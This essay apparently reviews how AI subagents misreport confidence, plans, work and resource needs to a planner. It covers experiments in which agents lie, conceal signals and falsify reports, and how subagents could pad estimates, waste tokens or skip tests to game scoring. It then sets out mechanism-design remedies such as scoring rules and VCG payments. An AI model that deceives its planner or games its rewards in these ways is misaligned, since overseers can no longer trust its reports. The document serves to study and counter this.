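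Zhou and colleagues stated the payoffs in the prompt, so their experiment shows that models will raise a figure when told that a higher one is rewarded. It can't show what subagents do when a planner uses their confidence without saying so. The frozen figure is also only a stand-in for belief, and if training had already inflated it, the comparison would miss that part of the exaggeration. Finally, the agents reported confidence, and they may not exaggerate requests for tokens in the same way.

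### When the prompt doesn't spell out the payoff

*Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, 2026) found almost the opposite in a simulated trading firm, where two traders reported their positions to a manager that could not see their actual holdings. In one version, budgets depended on the traders' real actions, so a false report gained nothing. In the other, the manager divided a fixed pot of capital based on the reports. Traders misreported in 23 of 1,200 decisions when lying could not benefit them and in only 4 of 1,200 when it could.

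The traders' standing instructions stressed individual profit, budget and rank but did not mention that reporting a false position might bring in capital. The traders would have had to work that out, whereas Zhou and colleagues told their agents how selection worked. This may explain much of the difference, but there are other possible explanations. A confidence figure is a judgement, so an agent can raise it slightly without obviously lying, which is harder to do with a plain fact like a position. The traders also all ran on one older model, Llama-3.3-70B, and it isn't clear that lying would have benefited them. Zhang and colleagues treat the question as unresolved.

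The traders were more inclined to keep quiet than to lie. In the version with the shared pot, they withheld a useful market signal from each other in 47 decisions. A planner that only checks whether statements are true would miss such omissions.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found far more false reports when they gave an agent an explicit private goal. Two simulated drones explored a grid. One knew the value of every cell and reported them to the other. Both had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own score second. The informed drone gave false values in 72 of 128 reports, including some in each of the eight runs.

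In one round the informed drone described a cell worth 2 as worth 0, and a cell worth 1 as worth 2. Its partner went to the cell worth 1, and the informed drone took the cell worth 2. The team still got the two best cells, so the lie was consistent with the order of goals in the prompt. In another round the informed drone described a hazardous cell as worth 1, which could have hurt the team if its partner had gone there. Huang and colleagues describe no comparison runs without the private goal, so some of the 72 may have been mistakes.

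### Private plans and public announcements

A subagent also reports what it is going to do, such as run a certain scan or stay within 200,000 tokens. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do what they announce. Groups of five agents played six standard games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose what to do. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, and each combination of models and game had 20 runs.

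How often a model broke its announcement varied so much between games that a single figure for its general honesty would mean little. In one game, five agents split a restaurant bill. Each gets 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one, but an agent does better by ordering the expensive meal and sharing the cost, whatever the others do. In groups of identical agents, GPT-5.2 broke its announcement 96.7% of the time in this game but only 15.3% of the time in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Claude never broke its announcement in the effort game but did so 61.9% of the time in a game where someone has to volunteer. Llama's rates ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%.

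In the settings where agents most often acted differently from what they had announced, their private plans had already described the switch in over 90% of cases. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game, where it had planned only 4.5% of its switches.

Some of the agents became more honest with experience. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the restaurant game, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. In mixed groups of Claude and GPT-5.2, both models at first usually announced the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive meal truthfully, but they were no more cooperative, because they still ordered it.

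Scores in mixed groups could also be very unequal. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points a round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Llama seemed to treat the others' announcements as commitments. A planner built on one company's model could make the same mistake with subagents built on another's.

The prompts make these rates hard to apply to ordinary work. Each agent's prompt described a strategic game and included the instruction to "maximize your outcome". The private planning form had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which comes close to suggesting that the two might differ. A written plan may also not reflect how the model reached its decision. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

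### A consultant and its supervisor

*LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a setup closer to that of a planner reading work reports. One agent, the performer, worked through 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up, such as analysing user research and planning a launch, with up to three attempts at each. A supervisor agent judged each attempt, gave feedback and kept a running score of its trust in the performer. Unexpected events, such as an investor's deadline, put the performer under pressure. Afterwards a third model, the auditor, read the whole history and flagged deception.

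Across 11 models with 20 runs each, the share of interactions the auditor flagged as deceptive ranged from 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.3% for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. It classed most of these as falsification and fewer as concealment or evasion. The supervisor placed less trust in models with higher rates, so some of the deception was probably visible in their reports. The auditor found 7.1% more cases when it read the whole history than when it looked only at the step after each event.

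Xu and colleagues examined the effect of pressure in two models and found that deception increased as pressure went from low to high. But pressure also made the work harder. A mild event might remove part of a survey, while a critical one removed all the original research. A performer with no data has to either admit that it can't do the task or make something up, and language models make things up even when they have nothing to gain. The auditor could tell that a claim had no support but not whether the performer believed it, so the deception rates mix honest error with strategic misreporting.

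One case looks more like misreporting. The supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to give a "round ID" when it cited outside documents. The model claimed to have "internalized" the requirement but kept citing incorrectly. Even this claim might be a stock reply to criticism.

Xu and colleagues checked the auditor against human judgements. But the company was imaginary and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current subagents.

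### Requests from a shared pool

None of these agents had to ask for compute. Huang and colleagues ran a simulation in which five agents did. The agents handled images, text, video, code and voice, and shared a server with a capacity of 20 teraflops (a measure of computing speed). In each of five rounds, every agent requested between 2 and 8. If the total came to more than 20, each agent received

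request × (20 / total requested)²

If all five agents ask for 4 teraflops, they each get 4. If one asks for 8 while the others ask for 4, the total requested is 24, and it gets 5.6 while the others get 2.8 each. About 3.3 teraflops are left unallocated. If all five ask for 8, they get 2 each. Under this formula, an agent gets the most by asking for 8, whatever the others do.

The researchers tried three prompts. One told agents to put their own quality first, one told them to put staying within capacity first, and one gave both goals without ranking them. Total demand was too high under all three, though less so under the two that didn't put the agent's own quality first. Telling the agents each round how much the server had cut their grants did not solve the problem.

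This shows agents asking for too much but not padding their requests. More compute always improved an agent's work, so no agent had a true need that it could overstate, and asking for 8 was greedy but not a false statement.

Other experiments on shared resources have the same gap. In a different simulation by Huang and colleagues, agents competed for cheap hours on a graphics processor and could move one another up the queue. When these moves were free, two agents tended to help each other and shut out the third, but they did so through the queue's rules, not by misstating their needs. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026), agents bid for shares of a fixed resource, so they stated what they would pay rather than how much they needed.

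No experiment seems to have directly tested yet whether subagents pad their requests for tokens, time or money. A direct test would need tasks whose usual resource use the researchers knew from earlier runs. They could record a subagent's estimate, say 200,000 tokens for a conversion script, and then have it request a budget under different rules. If the subagent asked for 300,000 tokens when a larger budget brought some advantage, and its request didn't rise similarly in a neutral condition, that would be padding.

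### Goals or a role

These results could mean that the agents have goals that their reports serve, or that they are playing the role the prompt describes. When a prompt describes a strategic game with private plans, the model has already seen many stories in which the players of such games bluff.

The best evidence that agents lie in pursuit of goals is that their reports often change with how much a lie would gain them, even when their instructions stay the same. Claude and GPT-5.2 stopped making false announcements once these no longer fooled anyone. In simulated markets, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) found that traders' public comments were most deceptive in the first round. By the last round, telling the truth could no longer reduce their profit. But an agent playing the role of a competent trader would behave the same way, so this evidence doesn't rule out role-playing.

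Some results fit role-playing better than deception for gain. Claude broke all its announcements in the first round of the restaurant game, before it had seen whether that worked. Llama nearly always announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, though the false statement had no obvious benefit to it. GPT-4o became less deceptive under critical pressure, when it tended to remind itself to be honest and reliable, perhaps because the situation resembled a test of integrity.

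Assigning an agent a role seems to be enough to make it shade its reports, and nothing in this evidence requires a goal that lasts beyond the prompt. That is only mildly reassuring, because ordinary prompts assign roles too. A subagent told to act as an ambitious contractor may well shade its bids as a real one might.

Experimenters could test whether an agent is pursuing a goal or playing a role by making the two conflict. For example, the prompt could describe a confident expert but include examples in which the planner chooses the agents with the lowest figures. An agent that wants to be chosen should lower its figure, while one playing the expert should keep it high. Researchers could also describe the same payoffs in plain and in competitive language, or vary their size, as *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) does with the share of the payoff an agent keeps when it decides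 whether to make a costly query. If the shading follows the payoffs through all these changes, including payoffs the agent had to discover for itself, that would be good evidence of a goal. If the shading follows the wording instead, the way to fix it is to improve the prompt.

Until someone runs such tests, a planner can take the simple precaution of not telling subagents that their figures decide who gets the work. The traders made 4 false reports in 1,200, which is some reason to think this helps, but it won't remove a habit learned in training, and a subagent may guess how the planner uses its answer. The planner also can't stay silent if it wants to use a reward for accuracy, because such a reward can't influence a subagent that has neither read about it nor trained under it. It has to announce the reward and set a rule under which exaggerating doesn't increase it.

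## Scoring one subagent so that an honest estimate pays best

Suppose a planner awards points for estimates, and its subagents try to earn as many as they can. The most obvious rules encourage dishonest estimates. A penalty for overruns alone encourages subagent A to pad its estimate, and a reward for low estimates encourages it to ask for too little. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) similarly argues that when companies tie pay to budgets, managers and their superiors both lie while drawing up the budget and then manipulate the results.

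The planner needs an estimate in advance because it has to divide its million tokens before the work starts. Lowering A's score for each token it uses, without asking for an estimate, would discourage waste but wouldn't give the planner that figure.

### A bonus formula from Soviet factories

Soviet planners had this problem with production targets, and in 1971 they began to introduce a new bonus formula. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out how a factory would respond. The planners proposed a target and a bonus, and the factory could choose a higher target for a larger bonus or a lower target for a smaller one. It then earned a little extra for producing more than its chosen target and lost a lot for producing less.

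Weitzman noted that the formula also works for costs, for example when a government hires a firm to build an experimental reactor and the firm has a much better idea of the price. For tokens it becomes

reward = K − β × e − γ × max(c − e, 0) + α × max(e − c, 0)

where e is the estimate, c is the number of tokens the job actually takes, K is a fixed sum, and 0 < α < β < γ. Each token in the estimate costs A β points. Each token it leaves unused returns α points, and each token it uses beyond the estimate costs γ.

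Suppose α = 0.2, β = 0.5 and γ = 2, in points per thousand tokens, and A knows exactly how many tokens the job will take. Each thousand tokens A adds to the estimate lowers its score by 0.5 points and raises it by 0.2, a net loss of 0.3. Each thousand it leaves out raises its score by 0.5 points but later lowers it by 2, a net loss of 1.5. A therefore scores highest by reporting the true figure.

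Usually A is uncertain. Let F(e) be the probability, in A's own judgement, that the job will take no more than e. Raising the estimate by one unit costs β. It saves γ if the job takes more than e, which has probability 1 − F(e), and returns α otherwise. Raising it is therefore worthwhile as long as

γ × (1 − F(e)) + α × F(e) > β

The left side falls as e rises, so A should stop where the two sides are equal:

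F(e) = (γ − β) / (γ − α)

With the coefficients above, this is 1.5/1.8, or about 83%. A earns the most on average by reporting its own 83rd percentile, the figure it thinks has an 83% chance of being enough. The truth-inducing pay that nearly eliminated padding in the budgeting experiments follows the same principle.

The planner chooses the percentile when it sets the coefficients. For example, if β is halfway between α and γ, the best report is the median. Weitzman recommended basing the coefficients on real costs. For a planner, β would be the value of a token it can count on from the start, α the value of a token it gets back at the end, and γ the loss from having to find a token at short notice. A's score then reflects the planner's gains and losses, so the grant that is best for A is also best for the planner.

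### What a padded estimate costs

The table applies the rule to the conversion script, with K = 500 and tokens in thousands. The probability of each token count is simplified from A's record on similar jobs.

| A's estimate | Job takes 150 (25%) | 250 (25%) | 350 (25%) | 500 (15%) | 900 (10%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 395 | 375 | 175 | −125 | −925 | 125 |
| 350 | 365 | 345 | 325 | 25 | −775 | 185 |
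| 500 | 320 | 300 | 280 | 250 | −550 | 207.5 |
| 900 | 200 | 180 | 160 | 130 | 50 | 159.5 |

The best estimate is 500,000, the lowest figure with at least an 83% chance of being enough. If A pads the estimate to 900,000, it loses 120 points in nine cases out of ten and gains 600 in the tenth, for an average loss of 48.

The planner set the coefficients that made 500,000 tokens the best answer, so the 150,000 above the job's average of about 350,000 isn't padding.

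Under this formula, A would earn the full 500 points by estimating zero and doing nothing. Weitzman avoided this problem by assuming that the factory's inputs and mix of products were fixed. To prevent it, a planner would have to award points only for work that passes a check. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) derives the best linear contract for an agent that secretly chooses both its model and its token budget, but its main analysis assumes that checking the result costs nothing.

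### Percentiles, averages and probabilities

The same reward can be written as

reward = K − β × c − (β − α) × max(e − c, 0) − (γ − β) × max(c − e, 0)

The term β × c lowers A's reward in proportion to the tokens it uses, and the last two terms penalise errors in the estimate. Those two terms form a proper scoring rule for a percentile, meaning a reward that the forecaster expects to maximise by reporting its true belief. Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, gives a short proof that such a rule still works when forecasts and outcomes are measured on another increasing scale, such as a logarithmic one. On a logarithmic scale, estimating twice the true figure incurs the same penalty on a 20,000-token job as on a 2-million-token job, which suits a planner whose jobs vary widely in size.

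A planner that wants an average needs a different score. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) sets out which scores suit which question. Squared error rewards an honest average, while a score for a percentile must have the piecewise-linear shape of the formula above, apart from changes of scale. A planner that asks for both should therefore score each with its own rule and tell the subagent which rule applies to each.

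For a probability of success, the planner can use the Brier score as a penalty. If B believes its chance of fixing the crash is p but reports r, its expected penalty is

p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r² = p × (1 − p) + (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r = p. If B believes 50%, reporting 55% raises its expected penalty only from 0.25 to 0.2525. As with the web-search agents, a benefit from appearing confident can easily outweigh that increase. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) gives the logarithmic score as another proper rule. Its penalty is infinite when a forecaster assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so it strongly discourages false certainty.

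### A regulator's menu

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, used a related rule, the Information Quality Incentive, for companies that had good reason to inflate their cost forecasts. These companies run electricity and gas networks, which are monopolies. Ofgem sets their spending allowances years in advance and depends on their forecasts because they know much more about their costs than it does. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024) dates the incentive to price controls between 2005 and 2021.

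Ofgem compared each company's forecast with its own estimate of efficient spending. A higher forecast brought a somewhat larger allowance, but it reduced the share of any savings the company could keep and could turn an upfront reward into a penalty. Economists call this a menu because a company chooses its terms by choosing its forecast.

*British Gas Trading Limited*, a UK competition authority ruling on an appeal against Ofgem, gives the payoffs for a company that expected to spend exactly what Ofgem had estimated and then did. The amounts are in millions of pounds per £100 million of Ofgem's estimate.

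| Forecast, as a share of Ofgem's estimate | Gain without the upfront payment | Gain with it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| 110% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 120% | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 130% | 3.4 | −0.6 |

The upfront payment made an honest forecast the most profitable, but a company that added 10% lost only £0.2 million. Modest padding cost little because the loss, as with the Brier score, grows with the square of the exaggeration.

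Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) reports that companies' forecasts were systematically above their expected spending, by as much as 23% in one group. Some of the gap may have come from real savings, but the terms for gas distribution penalized exaggeration only slightly. A company that spent £85 million earned £12.4 million if it had forecast that sum and £12.1 million if it had forecast £105 million. Ofgem considered a steeper menu that would have raised this £0.3 million penalty to £2 million.

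The menu also worked as designed only if companies couldn't influence Ofgem's estimate, but Ofgem based that estimate partly on the companies' forecasts. In the appeal, the electricity companies pointed out that when they cut their forecasts by £743 million, Ofgem's view of efficient spending fell by £625 million. So a company could hope that a high forecast would raise the estimate Ofgem judged it against. A planner would recreate this problem if it set K from A's own estimates.

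Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) announced that Ofgem would drop the incentive because of the high forecasts. Some respondents thought the incentive would have worked better if Ofgem had shared the design earlier, and one company thought it had been better than no incentive. Its replacement rewarded forecasts below an independent benchmark and penalised poorly justified costs where Ofgem had no benchmark. In 2024 some companies asked for the old incentive back, but Ofgem kept a revised version of the replacement. Ofgem evidently found independent knowledge of costs more useful than a refined menu.

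Ofgem also considered a scheme from Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, in which companies with lower forecasts kept a larger share of their savings. In Ofgem's example, a forecast of 80% of the regulator's figure earned a company at least as much as any higher forecast, no matter how much it then spent. A planner that copied this scheme should expect low estimates even from subagents that knew they would use more.

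### Making an estimate come true

If the planner scored only accuracy, A could estimate 500,000 tokens, finish after 300,000 and waste the rest to get a perfect score. The Soviet formula discourages this because A would lose 40 points by not returning the 200,000 tokens.

That protection fails if A has a better use for the tokens. Suppose further checks raise the chance that the planner accepts A's work, and that this is worth v points per thousand tokens. If v is between 0.2 and 2, A will keep checking until it reaches its estimate and then stop, so its forecasts will look perfect whenever the job needed fewer tokens than that. A will also raise its estimate, because v replaces α in the percentile formula. If v is 0.4, A should report its 94th percentile. Once v reaches 0.5, each extra token in the estimate gains A at least as many points as it loses, and A should ask for as many as it can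 get.

Weitzman analysed a related case in which a factory that would otherwise miss its target makes extra effort to reach it. He saw this as an advantage because planners could then rely on the target. A subagent can also stay within its estimate, but it may do so by skipping tests. If A loses only 1 point for every thousand tokens it saves by skipping tests, that figure replaces γ, and A's best report falls to about its 63rd percentile. A then skips tests on the jobs that would otherwise have exceeded the estimate.

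The planner could raise α so that A gains more by returning tokens, but A would then also lose less by padding. A more promising remedy is to get the estimate from one copy of a model and give the job to another copy that isn't shown the estimate and so can't aim for it. However, both copies may have to read the same files. If that takes too much compute to do for every job, the planner can use two copies for a random sample of jobs and check whether token use differs when the worker is shown the estimate.

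### Targets that tighten after good runs

The Soviet formula deals with one job at a time, but planners often use the last result to set the next target. Suppose the planner lowers A's next proposed budget by one token for every token A saves now. For each thousand tokens it leaves unused, A earns 0.2 points now but loses 0.5 points on the next job, because K equals the proposed bonus plus β times the proposed budget. A therefore scores higher overall if it wastes the tokens.

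This is the ratchet effect, which Soviet managers knew well. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models an enterprise that weighs a higher reward now against harder targets later. The ratchet effect is also central to Tirole and Laffont (1988), who study short-term contracts between a principal and an agent. The principal draws sensible conclusions from the first result and changes the terms to match.

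One response is to fix the terms for a long time. The Soviet reform was supposed to fix its coefficients for five years, but Weitzman couldn't tell whether planners were doing this. Grigoriadis states in lecture slides that the scheme failed in practice because of the ratchet effect.

Relaxing the terms after estimates are submitted can also do harm. Ofgem relaxed its menu after the electricity companies had submitted their plans, which cut their combined net penalty from about £290 million to £3 million. British Gas objected that the change came too late to improve the plans and would teach companies to expect leniency. The competition authority ruled in *British Gas Trading Limited* that Ofgem could make some adjustment but had gone too far, and it added £78 million back to the penalties. A planner can avoid both problems if it fixes and announces K and the coefficients before it asks for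 estimates.

Another option is to base a worker's target on other workers' results, as IESE Insight recommends to managers, so that the worker's own good result has little effect on its next target. Competition may also help. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in experiments without competition for workers or jobs, but competition nearly eliminated them. Comparing subagents protects a planner less if they are all copies of one model and waste tokens in the same way.

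The planner can still use A's record to improve its own forecasts. It should just avoid using that record to set A's reward.

### Caution

The derivation assumes that A cares only about its average reward. If the job takes 900,000 tokens, an estimate of 500,000 loses 550 points, while an estimate of 900,000 earns 50. A cautious subagent might therefore pad its estimate, as cautious people did in the budgeting experiments. Weitzman found that risk aversion makes a factory choose an easier target, which for tokens means a higher estimate. Even a subagent with no general dislike of risk would pad its estimate if the planner stopped using any subagent whose score fell below zero.

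Kiefer describes a lottery that removes the effect of caution. After the job, the planner draws a random number of tokens between zero and a million. If the number is above A's estimate, A wins a fixed prize provided the job took no more tokens than that number. If the number is at or below A's estimate, A wins the same prize with a probability of 83%.

Suppose the number is 600,000. With its honest estimate of 500,000, A has a 90% chance of the prize, because the job has a 90% chance of taking no more than 600,000 tokens. If A had padded its estimate to 900,000, its chance would have been only 83%. Now suppose the number is 400,000. The honest estimate gives A an 83% chance, while an estimate of 350,000 would have given it 75%. The honest estimate is best whatever number the planner draws. Because A either wins the prize or gets nothing, its attitude to risk doesn't change which estimate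 is best.

### What a reward can't supply

A scoring rule can't correct a mistaken belief. If A thinks every job will take half as many tokens as it does, it will honestly report 250,000 instead of 500,000. Its average reward will fall from 207.5 to 125 points, and the planner will have a bad estimate. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* also points out that standard scoring rules assume the forecaster has a precise probability. A subagent facing an unfamiliar kind of crash may have only a range.

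A reward can give the subagent a reason to find out more before it answers. Kiefer notes that the size of the reward doesn't change which report is best but does affect how much work an expert puts into it. If A could learn exactly how much compute the conversion script would take before answering, its average reward would rise from 207.5 to about 324 points. At 0.5 points per thousand tokens, that gain would offset about 230,000 tokens of exploration. This is an upper limit, since reading the code rarely reveals the exact amount.

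The scoring rule works only if the subagent responds to points. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can change in response to it, and proposes measuring that response instead of assuming it. A planner can test this by changing γ from 2 to 0.8, which moves the best report from the 83rd percentile to the median. For the conversion script, A's estimate should fall from 500,000 tokens to between 250,000 and 350,000. If A's estimates don't change over many such tests, the rule probably isn't influencing them, and the planner should treat them like any other unrewarded guess.

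## Choosing among competing subagents with VCG payments

A scoring rule deals with one subagent at a time. When several subagents could do the same job, the planner uses their reports to choose between them, which gives each subagent a new reason to misreport. Economists study such problems in mechanism design. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, compares the field to engineering because its practitioners design economic rules much as computer scientists design algorithms.

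### Buying one job at the second-lowest cost

Suppose that A, B and C are all certain to succeed at writing the conversion script. Their costs, which only they know, are 30, 20 and 45 points. If the planner picks the lowest report and pays the winner what it reported, B gains nothing by reporting 20 and would do better to report 29. But if the planner pays the winner the second-lowest report, B can report 20, get the job and receive 30, for a gain of 10.

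B can't improve on this by lying, because a subagent's report affects whether it wins but not how much it receives if it does. A's report sets B's payment at 30, so any lower report from B brings the same amount, and a higher one would lose B the job and its 10-point gain. A could win by reporting less than 20, but it would then receive 20 for work that costs it 30.

The economist William Vickrey analysed auctions of this kind in 1961. Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973) extended the idea to choices among many possible outcomes, so economists call the general rule the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves or VCG mechanism. For each way x of dividing the work, let V(x) be its value to the planner and c(j, x) the cost that subagent j reports. The planner chooses the x with the highest net value, V(x) minus all the reported costs. It then pays each subagent i

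payment = V(x) − (reported costs of the others) − H

where H is the highest net value the planner could have had without i. In the example, if the script is worth 100, H for B is 100 − 30 = 70, and B receives 100 − 0 − 70 = 30, as before.

The proof that truth is a best report takes only a few lines. After subtracting its true cost, subagent i is left with

V(x) − (reported costs of the others) − (i's true cost) − H

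Subagent i's payoff is the net value of the planner's choice x, calculated with i's true cost, minus H, the best net value available without i. Subagent i can't change H, which depends only on the others. If i reports truthfully, the planner chooses the x that maximizes this net value. A false report can only change x, which can't make i better off. A truthful subagent also never loses by taking part, because the best net value with i available is at least H.

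To get honest reports, the planner may have to pay more than the work costs. It gave B 30 points for work that cost 20, and would have given B 95 if A had reported 95 and C had not bid. In a thesis on truthful mechanisms, Archer finds that payments can be significantly higher than costs, and that in some natural cases every truthful mechanism has this problem.

### When the job can fail

B's cost may be low because it works carelessly. Suppose the script is worth 100 points if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A succeeds with probability 0.9 at a cost of 30, and B succeeds with probability 0.6 at a cost of 20. A's expected net value is 0.9 × 100 − 30 = 60 and B's is 40, so the planner should now choose A. But the planner has to learn these probabilities from A and B.

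Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, show why this is harder than learning costs. If attempts cost nothing and the planner pays a fixed sum for success to whoever reports the highest chance, every subagent should report 100%. Applying VCG directly fails as well, because the winner's payment would then include its own reported probability. Their solution is to replace that probability with what actually happens. The winner receives the value of the result minus the net value expected from the next-best subagent:

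- on success, 100 − 40 = 60 points
- on failure, 0 − 40 = −40 points

A's average gain is 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 40 − 30 = 20 points. Now suppose that B falsely claims a success probability of 0.95. Its apparent net value of 75 beats A's 60, so it gets the job, with a payment of 100 − 60 = 40 on success and −60 on failure. Its true probability is still 0.6, so its average gain is

0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 − 20 = −20

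B loses 20 points on average, which is exactly the net value lost by using B instead of A.

When A does the job, the planner keeps 40 points whether or not the script works, so A bears all the risk. A also has the right incentive to be careful, because success brings it 100 points more than failure, which is what success is worth to the planner before payments. A test that costs 2 points is therefore worth running if it raises the chance of success by more than two percentage points. For the same reason, Porter and colleagues note that their results still hold if agents can fail on purpose.

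However, A would win and receive the same payments with any reported probability above 0.7, so the true probability is only one of its best reports. VCG is enough for choosing between A and B, but a planner that also wants to know how much to set aside for a second attempt has to reward accuracy separately.

The rule also doesn't correct honest overconfidence. If B sincerely believes its chance of success is 0.95, it will report that, win the job and lose 20 points on average. This is a serious problem with agents as overconfident as those in Kaddour and colleagues' tests. If losses counted in its training, a subagent could learn from repeated losses to lower its estimates. A subagent that doesn't learn from them will keep winning jobs it does badly.

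### When tasks depend on one another

The same rule works for several tasks at once if their combined value is the sum of their separate values. It can become very expensive if the tasks are valuable only together. Suppose the script and the crash fix are worth 100 points together and nothing separately, and that only A can write the script and only B can fix the crash, each at a cost of 10 and with certain success. The planner pays A the 100 points of value, minus B's cost of 10, minus the 0 it would have without A, which comes to 90. It pays B 90 by the same reasoning, so it pays 180 points in total for work worth 100.

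Porter and colleagues prove that, with two or more agents and two or more tasks, no rule can always choose the best division of the work while also making truth a best report whatever the others do, keeping truthful agents from losing by taking part, and keeping the planner from making a loss.

They prove the same when one task can't start until another has succeeded, as when the staff guide has to wait for the script. In their example, the second task is worth 5 points and the first is worth nothing by itself. Agent 1 can do the first task at a cost of 2 and the second at a cost of 1. Agent 2 can do neither, but it claims that it can do the first at a cost of 1. If agent 1 is truthful, the planner gives the first task to agent 2, which fails, so agent 1 never starts the second and earns nothing. If agent 1 claims costs of 0 and 4 instead, it gets both tasks. The planner must then pay it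 at least 4, because a truthful agent with those costs must not make a loss. Agent 1's real cost is 3, so lying earns it at least 1 point.

A subagent that expects a colleague to exaggerate may therefore gain by lying too. Porter and colleagues recover a weaker guarantee by basing each payment on what all the agents achieved rather than on the probabilities the others reported. Each agent then does best by reporting truthfully, as long as the others do too.

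### Paying after the planner has seen the cost

Most buyers never learn what a job cost the seller, but a planner can read a subagent's token count and running time. Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, studied how much such information helps in a scheduling problem. A planner wants to spread tasks across machines so that the last machine finishes as early as possible, but only each machine's owner knows how long that machine will take.

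VCG minimises total cost, so it isn't designed to finish a job as soon as possible. Suppose cost is working time, and a job has four equal parts that each take A 10 minutes and B 30. VCG would give all four parts to A, which would finish in 40 minutes. If B did one part while A did the other three, total working time would rise to 60 minutes, but the job would be finished after 30.

In what Nisan and Ronen call a mechanism with verification, the planner pays after measuring how long each subagent took. It can reimburse A for its measured time and add a bonus that shrinks by a point for every minute until the job is finished. The reimbursement cancels A's own cost, so A gains only from the bonus, which is highest when the planner divides the work using A's true speed. If A claims to need 30 minutes per part in order to do less, the planner gives each subagent two parts. B then takes 60 minutes,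 so the job finishes 30 minutes later and A's bonus falls by 30 points. The planner calculates the finishing time from A's measured times and B's reported ones, so A's bonus doesn't change if B runs faster or slower than it reported.

Nisan and Ronen found an optimal mechanism of this kind, but the computing time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem. For a special case they found a fast mechanism that comes as close to the optimum as one likes. The billing project has four subtasks and three subagents, so a planner could check all 81 ways to assign the work. *The power of verification for one-parameter agents* (Auletta, De Prisco and colleagues, 2009) later proved that verification also helps when each agent's private information is a single number.

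With reimbursement, however, a subagent that would finish well before the others can work slowly without delaying the job, and the planner pays for the wasted time. The planner could limit this by capping the reimbursement at what similar jobs have used.

Knowing the cost also lets the planner use smaller fines. In the script example, A gains 30 points after a success and loses 70 after a failure, net of its own cost. If the planner refunds A's measured cost of 30 and then pays or charges a tenth of those amounts, A gains 3 or loses 7, for an average gain of 2. B still loses 2 points on average if it makes its false claim. Porter and colleagues point out that planners can rescale payments this way only if they can verify costs. Otherwise the payments would shrink but the subagents' costs would not, which would change the reports that benefit the subagents most.

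### Routing work between model providers

Money is a natural payment when the competitors are different companies. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who divides a job among several model providers. Each provider privately knows its cost per unit of work, which varies with electricity prices, demand and how busy its hardware is.

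The assignments affect one another because a new provider must process all the accumulated text, while the old one may be able to reuse what it has already processed. For example, a coding assistant might plan with an expensive model, switch to a cheaper one for a routine edit, and return to the expensive one to check the result. Each switch requires processing the context again, and the two charges for this can exceed the saving on the edit.

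The STAR mechanism calculates how much work each provider would have under every permitted assignment, adjusts the reported costs, and picks the assignment with the lowest adjusted cost. A provider never gets more work by reporting a higher cost, which is the only condition an assignment rule must meet for payments to make truthful reporting optimal. STAR pays for each block of work at the highest cost the provider could have reported and still kept that block.

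Suppose a provider would get 5 million tokens of work if it reported a cost of up to $3 per million, 2 million if it reported between $3 and $6, and none above that. Its true cost is $2 per million. If it reports $2, it receives $3 per million for the 3 million tokens it would lose by reporting more than $3, and $6 per million for the other 2 million. It receives $21 in total for work that costs it $10, a profit of $11. If it reports $4, it gets only 2 million tokens of work and receives $12 for work that costs it $4, a profit of $8. As in the second-price auction, the provider's report determines how much work it gets but not the price of any block of tokens.

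The adjustment keeps the user's total payment low. If a provider's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between a minimum a and some maximum, STAR treats a report of c as 2c − a. Suppose X's cost lies between $1 and $5 and Y's between $3 and $5. If X reports $3 and Y reports $3.50, STAR treats the reports as $5 and $4, so Y gets the work even though X is cheaper. Favouring Y reduces the premium the user must pay X for honesty. If the user is wrong about how the costs are distributed, providers still can't do better than reporting their true costs, but the expected payment may not be the lowest possible.

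However, STAR makes providers truthful only about the price of a unit of work. Liu and colleagues assume that everyone knows in advance how many tokens each task will take, but token use varies widely even when one model repeats the same task. A planner could combine STAR with a forecast of token use from its own logs, provided the providers can't influence it.

### Choosing by confidence near a cutoff

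Sometimes a planner chooses subagents by their stated confidence alone. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a coordinator chose two of six web-search agents this way. Many of the agents it didn't choose exaggerated their confidence to win a place, even when a Brier score rewarded accuracy.

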